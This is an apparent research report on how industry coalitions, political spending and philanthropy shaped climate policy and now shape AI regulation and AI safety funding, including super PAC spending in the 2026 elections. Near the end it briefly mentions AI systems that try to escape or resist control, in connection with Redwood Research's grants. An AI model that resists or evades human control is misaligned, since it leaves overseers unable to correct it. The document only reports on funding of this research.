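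Skocpol preferred a policy that would return most of the revenue from permits to households. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) quotes her as writing, "Citizens could understand and trust this policy." Canada's government tried something similar from 2019, charging for carbon in fuel and sending most of the money back to households. It scrapped the consumer charge in 2025 because the charge had become so unpopular.

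Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 through the simple-majority procedure, with no Republican votes. The law paid companies to build clean energy instead of charging them for carbon. Its passage supports Skocpol's view that courting Republicans was futile, and also her critics' view that the 60-vote rule was important. She is probably right that USCAP's strategy could not have passed a bill in 2010, but it is much less clear that her own strategy could have.

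### The AI industry's own groups

The Partnership on AI is the AI organization most like USCAP in its membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practices for AI. Half its board seats went to people from outside the companies, including a MacArthur Foundation program officer. But the partnership said at the start that it did not intend to lobby, and its recommendations are not binding. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how its member companies behaved.

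Only companies that build the most advanced AI models can join the Frontier Model Forum, so no outside group has the veto that EDF and NRDC had in USCAP. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It works on safety tests and standards, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

The forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers, mainly to develop ways of testing models. It started with a little over $10 million from the four founding companies and four donors: the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, which had mediated for USCAP, administered the fund at first. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 20 researchers for two years.

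Individual developers have gone further than these groups. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that follow federal or European rules as complying with the state's. That December, both companies expressed support for a similar New York law and asked for a federal one. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters.

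| Body or rule | Who pays | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| USCAP | Members' dues; foundations funded the environmental groups | Any member could block a proposal or leave |
| Partnership on AI | Companies and foundations | Any company may ignore its advice |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Developers may stay out or leave |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and four donors | Developers need not act on the research |
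| European Union's code of practice for AI models (2025) | Developers bear their own costs | Developers may decline to sign, as Meta did |
| California's SB 53 | Developers bear their own costs | No large developer it covers |

### Differences that matter

Some USCAP companies had a reason to want the law because it would cost them less than others. A maker of wind turbines or a utility with few coal plants gains when a carbon price hurts its rivals. The forum's members would all have to follow a safety law, and none of them sells an alternative to advanced AI. Their costs do differ somewhat, since a rule that holds developers responsible for what others do with their models is harder on a company that lets anyone download its models, as Meta has done. But companies that might profit from strict rules, such as auditors and insurers, are outside the forum.

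The companies in USCAP also committed to a numerical emissions target for 2050, so outsiders could check whether a bill met it and see how far Caterpillar had moved when it withdrew. By contrast, most of the AI laws that developers have endorsed require them to publish plans and report incidents, which a developer can support without accepting any limit on what it builds.

In both cases, companies have sought federal policy partly to escape other regulators. The threat of EPA rules led companies to join USCAP, and by 2010 senators working with the coalition were willing to take away the EPA's power over greenhouse gases. State laws now put similar pressure on AI developers, and OpenAI asked the federal government in 2025 to override them. If AI governance groups bargain over a federal law, they should expect state laws to be the first thing the companies ask them to give up.

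### What a foundation-backed coalition would need

Krupp and others who favor coalitions with industry would start with companies willing to accept a specific rule. For AI, these would probably have to include some buyers of the technology, such as banks and hospitals, because they bear some of the losses when it fails. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity, who opposed USCAP's deal, thought that environmentalists should negotiate only after "beating industry back". By his standard, AI advocacy groups should win more state laws before negotiating.

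Skocpol and the organizers of Health Care for America Now describe it as a coalition without the regulated companies. Its members first agreed on detailed principles, and most of those on the steering committee had to contribute two staff and $100,000 in cash, the same sum as USCAP's top dues. Atlantic began funding it early in 2008, more than a year before Congress wrote a bill. The coalition pressed for a public insurance plan, one of the more left-wing ideas that the Democratic candidates' experts were considering, and when that failed, it still worked to pass the law.

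The nearest equivalent in AI is Humanity AI, which ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard, announced in October 2025. They promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops, and no AI developer is a member. But the money covers education, culture and jobs as well as security, and the foundations have not agreed on a bill. An organizer could fairly easily recruit unions worried about jobs and parents worried about chatbots. It would be harder to persuade them to spend their own money on a law about testing advanced models, because such a law may seem as remote to them as carbon permits did to voters in 2009.

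## Industry money against climate policy and AI regulation

BP, Shell, Ford and General Motors negotiated for a climate law as members of USCAP, but they had earlier paid to prevent one through the Global Climate Coalition, which companies and trade associations from the oil, coal, car and electricity industries set up in 1989. The coalition was an early counter-network, meaning groups funded to oppose a policy or to dispute the expertise behind it. AI investors began building their own counter-network in 2025. It works mainly through elections, and another part of the AI industry funds its opponents.

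### The Global Climate Coalition

The coalition lobbied against limits on emissions and told Congress and the press that the science was too uncertain to act on. *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (2009), by the New York Times reporter Andrew Revkin, describes a 1995 draft in which the coalition's own advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". The advisers also rejected the main alternative explanations for warming, but the coalition left that part out of the version it circulated.

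The coalition's budget was small, at $1.68 million in 1997 according to the tax records Revkin cites, though that autumn the coalition and its allies also spent about $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. The United States never ratified the treaty, but little of that was due to the advertisements. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the senators' stated objections were about cost and China rather than science.

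BP left the coalition in 1997 and Shell in 1998. It closed in 2002, after President George W. Bush had rejected the treaty.

By then conservative think tanks were doing much of the same work. After the Reagan administration's attack on environmental rules provoked a backlash, opponents of the rules learned to challenge the science behind them instead, according to *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a count of 141 books skeptical of environmental problems published between 1972 and 2005, 130 of which had ties to conservative think tanks.

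### Counting the money

The best-known attempt to measure this network is Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014). Brulle, a sociologist then at Drexel University, listed think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate, and matched their tax filings with records of foundation grants. His data covered 91 organizations and 140 foundations from 2003 to 2010. The organizations took in just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace about $64 million, or 7 percent, to particular foundations.

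Some newspapers reported that opponents of climate policy were spending close to a billion dollars a year on climate, but Brulle's total was the groups' entire income, and a think tank such as the Heritage Foundation also works on taxes, defense and health care. Nisbet, who later tracked climate grants, had tried to separate out the climate work in a 2011 report, *Climate Shift*. He estimated that opponents of cap-and-trade took in $907 million in 2009 and spent about $259 million of it on climate and energy, while environmental groups took in $1.7 billion and spent about $394 million of it on those issues. These estimates depend on guesses about how each group divided its budget. If they are roughly right, the opponents' total income was three or four times their climate spending, and environmental groups had more money.

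Brulle's study couldn't settle that last point because it covered only one side. Drexel University (2013) announced it as the first of three parts, to be followed by a study of the environmental movement and a comparison of the two.

*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extended the count to 2018. Funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, according to CSSN, a network of climate social scientists where Brulle directs research. That is growth of 5.6 percent a year, so the 3.4 percent that CSSN gives is probably adjusted for inflation. The sums again cover everything the organizations do, not only their climate work.

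### Matching money to words

Yale sociologist Justin Farrell asked whether corporate money was connected to what the groups wrote. For *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), he collected 40,785 texts, totaling more than 39 million words, that 164 organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. A computer model sorted the texts into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Farrell then compared groups that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations with groups that had not.

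The funded groups were more likely to have written texts meant to polarize the issue. They also wrote more about certain themes, such as the claim that extra carbon dioxide is good for the planet, and over time their emphasis diverged from that of the other groups.

The drift is better evidence than a single snapshot, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. ExxonMobil had reason to choose groups that already agreed with it, and a group that was growing more hostile to climate policy would have looked like a better investment each year. Some of the groups Farrell counted as unfunded may also have received anonymous corporate gifts, though this would more likely hide a real difference between funded and unfunded groups than create a false one. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* later tried to link donors to specific claims, but it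 had only 14 observations after merging its data with Brulle's.

Some people doubt climate science without being paid to. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* quotes NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson, who says critics often assume that the oil industry has bought scientists outside the mainstream, "but that's not always true". The article also notes that the best-known skeptics tend to have ties to both industry and conservative groups, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

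Farrell's result therefore supports a modest conclusion. Corporate donors found writers who agreed with them and probably helped them reach more people.

### How donors stay out of the record

Brulle and his colleagues could not identify the source of 74 percent of the contributions in the 2021 study. One common legal way to give without being publicly named is through a donor-advised fund. The donor gives money to a public charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The charity usually follows the recommendation, and the public record lists the charity as the giver.

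DonorsTrust and its affiliate Donors Capital Fund pass on conservative donors' money without naming the donors. In Brulle's first study, their share of the traceable foundation money rose from about 3 percent in 2003 to about a quarter by the end of the study period. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the Koch foundations and ExxonMobil's foundation gave openly between 2003 and 2007, then largely disappeared from the records. They may have moved their giving to DonorsTrust, but this can't be confirmed from the filings, and ExxonMobil had announced that it would stop funding some of the groups it had supported. Donors across the political spectrum use such funds.

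Another way is to give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do some political work. It doesn't have to name its donors, and it reports how much it raised only in its annual tax return, according to *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. If it gives to a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), the public sees the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names.

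### Two AI networks

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. By the end of April 2026, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $25 million, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had given $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had together given $25 million. These figures come from a complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog on money in politics. The super PAC passes money to one committee that backs Republicans and another that backs Democrats.

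Its donors want a single national AI framework that overrides state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). They argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers and help China.

OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the network. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the head of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, told the publication in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. The network, like OpenAI, denies this. OpenAI's head of global affairs has said he advised others as they set up the network.

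Public First advocates stricter rules and has the same structure, with a nonprofit and a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. The condition matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for polling and education while other people's money pays for campaign ads. At least $5.5 million of that other money came from donors whom the group won't name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

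The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

### The Bores primary

The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company, although a firm linked to a Palantir co-founder had given $250,000 to Leading the Future's Republican arm.

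Reports of what the groups spent differ by many millions of dollars, and they came out at different times. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) appeared six days before the vote, and Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* appeared just after it. Sledge's analysis for the Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), came out in October, and Bloomberg's count, republished by NDTV Profit, came out in November.

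| Source | Against Bores ($ million) | For Bores ($ million) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | more than 7 | more than 10 | Spending up to mid-June |
| Transformer | more than 8 | more than 19 | All the AI-related super PACs |
| Sledge | 21.3 for both sides together | | The two main networks |
| Bloomberg | 8 | 15 | The two main networks |

Most of the gap comes from two groups that supported Bores separately from Public First. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded one, which spent $3.3 million. AI workers and others funded the other, DREAM NYC, which spent $2.5 million. Transformer puts Public First's spending at a little over $13 million. Adding the $8 million spent against Bores gives Sledge's $21.3 million, and adding the two separate groups brings the total to about $27 million. Bloomberg's $15 million for Public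 First is still about $2 million higher than Transformer's figure, perhaps because of late filings or spending that the group counts and the election records don't.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39 percent, with most of the votes counted. The industry's side spent less than half as much as Bores's supporters, but its spending is hard to credit for the result because Lasher had been the favorite all along. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman and at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The attacks on Bores brought him national press coverage, and his chances on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. His allies' $19 million is also hard to credit for his gains, since much of it arrived late and he had already closed most of the gap in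 the polls by May.

Leading the Future probably cared less about this seat than about frightening other legislators. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and many politicians heeded the warning. Leading the Future seems to have suffered more for its campaign than Fairshake did. OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take cues from either.

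### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. A few days after the vote, Bloomberg reported that 41 of the group's 48 congressional candidates had won and that two races, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, were still undecided. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that puts spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate seats at only $79 million. The two networks' own totals probably include state races and transfers to other groups.

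These win rates mostly reflect how each network chose its candidates. Leading the Future put much of its money into seats that its candidates were almost certain to win. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. The final share was probably a little higher, because groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

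White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of twelve competitive races. This is weak evidence about AI money, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single race, in which Brown won his way back to the Senate.

Democrats took control of Congress, and a national swing of that size explains the Republican losses better than anything the AI groups did. Republicans backed by Public First lost as well. Voters were also angry about data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races.

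Winning candidates didn't always side with the groups that had backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out who received the network's money, although the donors to the super PACs are on record. The network's two party committees sent more than $30 million through two new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept's analysis. Campaign Legal Center had complained in May that the companies hide who receives the money. It said both were formed on the same day in October 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses and had no websites. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the Federal Election Commission, which would have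 to decide, doesn't have enough members to act.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI also used a court case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven groups, NBC News reported that October. One was Encode, which had lobbied for California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for documents, including his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said his group could no longer get insurance.

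Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. His reason plausibly explains the questions about Encode's funding, since Musk had an obvious interest in finding allies. It is much harder to see why a suit about OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state safety law, and some of the subpoenaed groups had taken no part in the case. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena is a far greater burden for a group with a handful of employees than sending one is for OpenAI.

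Climate groups went through something similar in 2016, when Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed eight organizations that had helped build a case against ExxonMobil. Two were Rockefeller family foundations, so funders can become targets too.

### What each industry disputes

Fossil fuel companies and their allies disputed whether there was a problem at all, while the AI networks mostly dispute who should regulate and how. After Bores lost, Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Developers would find it awkward to deny the dangers of advanced AI, because several of their chief executives have warned about them. Researchers also disagree about those dangers far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so the industry has less need to manufacture doubt.

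Oil and coal companies only needed Congress to do nothing, and the Senate's 60-vote rule helped them defeat cap-and-trade. The AI industry is also at a disadvantage because Leading the Future's donors need Congress to pass a law, and state rules stay in force until it does. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI rules from a larger bill. After the election, a spokesman for the network pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes to pass, but so do most versions of the law his donors want.

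AI developers also fund both sides, which happened only occasionally in the climate fight. The Sierra Club took more than $25 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from the head of one company, for its campaign against coal, and had to explain the donations when Time reported them in 2012. Public First, which has taken money from Anthropic, is in a similar position. A company may sincerely support a safety law, but its funding lets opponents describe the law as a way to hurt its competitors.

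### Against a richer opponent

Foundations can't counter super PACs by funding their own, because tax law penalizes them for spending on election campaigns. Public First gets its money from companies and individuals, and that funding could disappear as quickly as Brockman's second gift did.

The 2026 results suggest that organizing and public education, which foundations can pay for, would have been a better investment than advertisements, since candidates now have reason to fear voters more than the industry's money. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the public's anger was about data centers, and a senator can satisfy it by opposing a data center in one county without supporting any testing of advanced models. Funders would have to pay people to connect that anger to the regulation of advanced models. Supporters of cap-and-trade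 started paying for that kind of work too late.

Foundations should also expect the opposition to grow when they succeed. Groups that fight climate policy tend to appear after governments have adopted environmental rules, according to a study described by the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability. Leading the Future was founded after states had begun to regulate AI. It still has about $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A grant that ends when a law passes would leave the law's supporters without money just as they need it. Core support is more useful than project grants, partly because groups can use it to pay a lawyer if they are subpoenaed.

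Brulle's work shows that one professor with tax filings can expose a good deal of hidden money. The AI safety side has made this harder for itself by hiding some of its own spending. Public First lists transparency as its top issue, but Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that it gave $2 million to a Latino political committee that supported Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, in his primary, and that neither group announced the payment before the vote. The payment was legal, and Rutinel was already the favorite.

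## How the AI safety and governance field was funded

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given more to AI safety and governance than any other donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy, which they co-founded, to find and recommend grants. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says the AI grants began in 2015. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it was moving from one main donor to several (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

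The field was tiny at the time. An early survey, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, to distribute to researchers.

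### An open competition in 2015

The Future of Life Institute used part of Musk's money to hold a competition for research grants, and nearly 300 people and teams applied. Open Philanthropy's staff read proposals with Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised them, and concluded that Musk's $6 million cap on the round would leave some good ones unfunded. They recommended adding $1,186,000, and the competition funded 37 projects in all. Open Philanthropy wrote that nobody could yet tell which research would prove useful. It mainly wanted to bring established academics into the field and avoid discouraging good applicants.

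Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the competition's winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or joined 87 workshops. But the competition would have gone ahead without the grant, so the staff called their own marginal effect "probably relatively small". About eight projects were funded because of the grant, at roughly $150,000 each. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The staff also worried that some academics were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. MacArthur had a similar problem with universities that used its money for existing posts.

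Few funders publish anything this frank about their own grants, and Open Philanthropy rarely did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, its staff had begun writing case studies of their impact but kept them internal, often because the studies drew on candid conversations with grantees.

### More money than grants to make

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, made AI one of its main priorities. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He thought that few people were working on the risks and that philanthropy is good at supporting a field patiently while it grows. But he found few grants ready to make, so he committed mostly senior staff time.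 He planned to fund academic centers, competitions, fellowships and independent policy analysis, much the same tools Ford and MacArthur had used.

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on Early Field Growth* gave some support for this plan. It looked at eight older fields, including bioethics, American environmentalism and the conservative legal movement, and found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships and professorships, often work. The list included cryonics, so it wasn't limited to successes, but it left out arms control.

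Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. He feared that paying people to talk about misuse of AI would give them a reason to seek as much attention as possible, and so bring on regulation too early. He also worried that his advisers were an echo chamber. To test this, he and his staff asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, many of them outside his circle, and held 25. Most of the people they met were broadly supportive, but a few prominent researchers whom he expected to be highly skeptical declined to talk, so the test missed some of the opinions he most needed to hear.

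Later in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start a center at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook. Like Ford's centers, this one gave a well-known scholar a base at a leading university. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits the Future of Life Institute with helping to win Karnofsky over to the cause.

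Governance grants were harder to choose. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, opens *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* with the Nunn-Lugar Act, which Carnegie's admirers often cite. Carnegie's experts knew what they wanted, because everyone agreed that unsecured Soviet warheads were dangerous. Muehlhauser, by contrast, often couldn't say whether a goal such as tighter AI regulation would reduce the danger from AI or increase it. Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its governance money into research on which goals were worth pursuing, for example at GovAI, a center that began at Oxford.

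### The Georgetown center

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Ford's first $3 million for Harvard's arms control program was worth about $17 million in 2019 dollars, so CSET started with more than three times as much.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives its reasons for funding the center (CSET). Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands for action on AI. It thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of rivals and too little about accidents and arms races. CSET would study foreign technology, write for policymakers and prepare people for government jobs.

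The grant was mostly a bet on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, as Ford's had been on Paul Doty. Matheny had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in private conversations with defense and intelligence leaders. It also liked that he seemed to share its interest in doing good cost-effectively. Helen Toner, one of his founding staff, came from Open Philanthropy. Such moves are common in small fields, as with MacArthur and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but they make it harder for a funder to judge a grantee impartially.

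When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it warned that CSET's advice might come too early to be useful and that CSET might provoke premature regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million that January and another $38.9 million over three years that August. Perhaps CSET had shown that it could do without him, but Open Philanthropy had also spent $55 million on the center and had an obvious reason to keep it open.

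By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. It received over $100 million for 2019 to 2025, nearly all from Open Philanthropy. The older foundations gave little by comparison. The Hewlett Foundation granted $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*).

Some of CSET's people went on to shape policy, including Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow who became President Biden's adviser on AI. But several of the people CSET hired, such as Matheny, already had long government careers, so their later jobs are weak evidence of what the center added. The Harvard center's claims about Ashton Carter are weak for the same reason.

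### Looking for founders

Open Philanthropy came late to large-scale funding of technical research. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under the name Coefficient Giving, it admits that it had been slow to see that better AI models made safety research more productive, and that it was "playing catch-up". It also funded researchers through regranters such as FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, which received $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. But FAR.AI considers only people whom established experts have nominated, according to *Grantmaking*, its page on the program.

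Open competitions are no longer the preferred method. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the governance team distinguishes "passive grantmaking", which covers renewals and incoming applications, from "active" work, in which staff decide what organization the field lacks and then look for someone to start it. Active work takes far more staff time per dollar. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed a request for proposals to free staff for active work, because nobody had sent good applications to fill some critical gaps.

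The amounts have grown very quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than seven times what private donors were giving to nuclear issues in a year when MacArthur announced its exit. Some of these commitments cover several years:

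- Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems do what people intend, received $160 million.
- Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, will receive more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, roughly what the Nuclear Threat Initiative spent on all its programs in 2025.

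Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for the hurry. Its staff now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and they want organizations that can spend the new money well to exist before it arrives.

It has also simplified its approval process, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant is for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety.

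McGeorge Bundy took similar shortcuts at Ford. But his 1973 arms control funding was backed by a consultants' report and a trustees' vote, which is probably more formal review than many larger AI grants get today. Coefficient Giving can answer that its staff specialize in AI, while Bundy had a whole foundation to run. Neither method shows whether people the funder doesn't know would have done better.

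The two funders differ more in who wanted the program. At Ford it was the president, Bundy, and the program faded after he left. Tuna says her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and she didn't at first share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She came around by watching AI improve and by trusting the staff closest to it. A program that several specialists have argued for should survive one resignation better than Bundy's did. But it could not survive the donors changing their minds, and they already set some limits. Coefficient Giving says some conservative groups may not be a good fit for Good Ventures, even when they might do useful work on AI policy.

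### Other donors and their priorities

Coefficient Giving tells other donors that it can usually offer them AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make. Coefficient is partly trying to attract donors, but it is also conceding that the preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures leave good projects unfunded. Outside donors gave more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice in the two years before it changed its name, mostly for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

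Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports the field mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes applications. Several evaluators each estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant, and software uses their estimates to propose how to divide the budget. Tallinn is more willing than Karnofsky was in 2016 to back restrictions on AI, such as liability laws and requirements for an off-switch.

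Longview Philanthropy, which also funds nuclear security, mostly advises wealthy donors but also runs some funds. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic research. It started a $10 million program on the science of AI safety in 2025, though its other AI grants mostly support using AI to speed up science.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission, could outspend all of them. Its 26 percent stake in the company was worth about $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Spending five percent of that each year would come to $6.5 billion, more than six times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. One of the foundation's early rounds gave $40.5 million to groups working on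 civic life and job training, an amount the head of the James Irvine Foundation called "embarrassingly small". Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and that by mid-2026 the foundation had no executive director. Until the foundation's board is separate from the company's, grantees will have reason to wonder whether they can safely criticize OpenAI.

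Governments pay for some of the same research. Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, which tests new models and also funds outside researchers. The Air Force took over the seismic stations from private donors, but in AI people also move from government to privately funded work. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, whose first grant is larger than Britain's initial £100 million.

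Humanity AI, the $500 million program of MacArthur, Ford and eight other foundations, puts much of its money into the kind of problem that Karnofsky largely set aside in 2016, such as AI's effects on jobs. He expected those effects to come on gradually, do less extreme damage and receive more attention from others. The two sets of funders therefore mostly complement each other, but Humanity AI's $100 million a year, spread over five subjects, is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving planned for AI in 2026.

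Ford and MacArthur have experience funding work on nuclear weapons that the newer donors lack, although most of the people who ran those programs have left. They may also have a habit of leaving the fields they fund. MacArthur was making its last nuclear grants about a year before it helped announce Humanity AI.

### Counting results

Informal estimates put the number of people working full time on AI safety and governance at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, roughly half of them on technical research. These counts depend on who qualifies, especially inside AI companies, but the growth is too large for definitions alone to explain. Funding has grown faster than the number of people. If the field still had 1,100 people in 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitments for that year alone would be more than $900,000 per person. This partly reflects computing power and multi-year grants, and partly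 higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer.

Estimates of the field's total funding are rougher. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding against climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI, around three or four times Coefficient Giving's own $168 million. But Coefficient Giving also describes its share of the field's funding as "concentrated", and the other donors were much smaller. The estimate probably counted kinds of work that the $168 million leaves out, because otherwise the multiple should have been larger than 20.

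The same October account lists what Coefficient Giving regards as its successes. These are the easiest to check:

| Grantee | Result claimed | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill from Stanford | A fixture in safety tests before new models come out | Government institutes have published results from it |
| Epoch AI | Reliable public data on AI progress | The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report cite it |
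| Redwood Research | Early work on controlling AI systems that resist | Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar research |
| MATS, a training program | 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety and security | The figure is the program's own |
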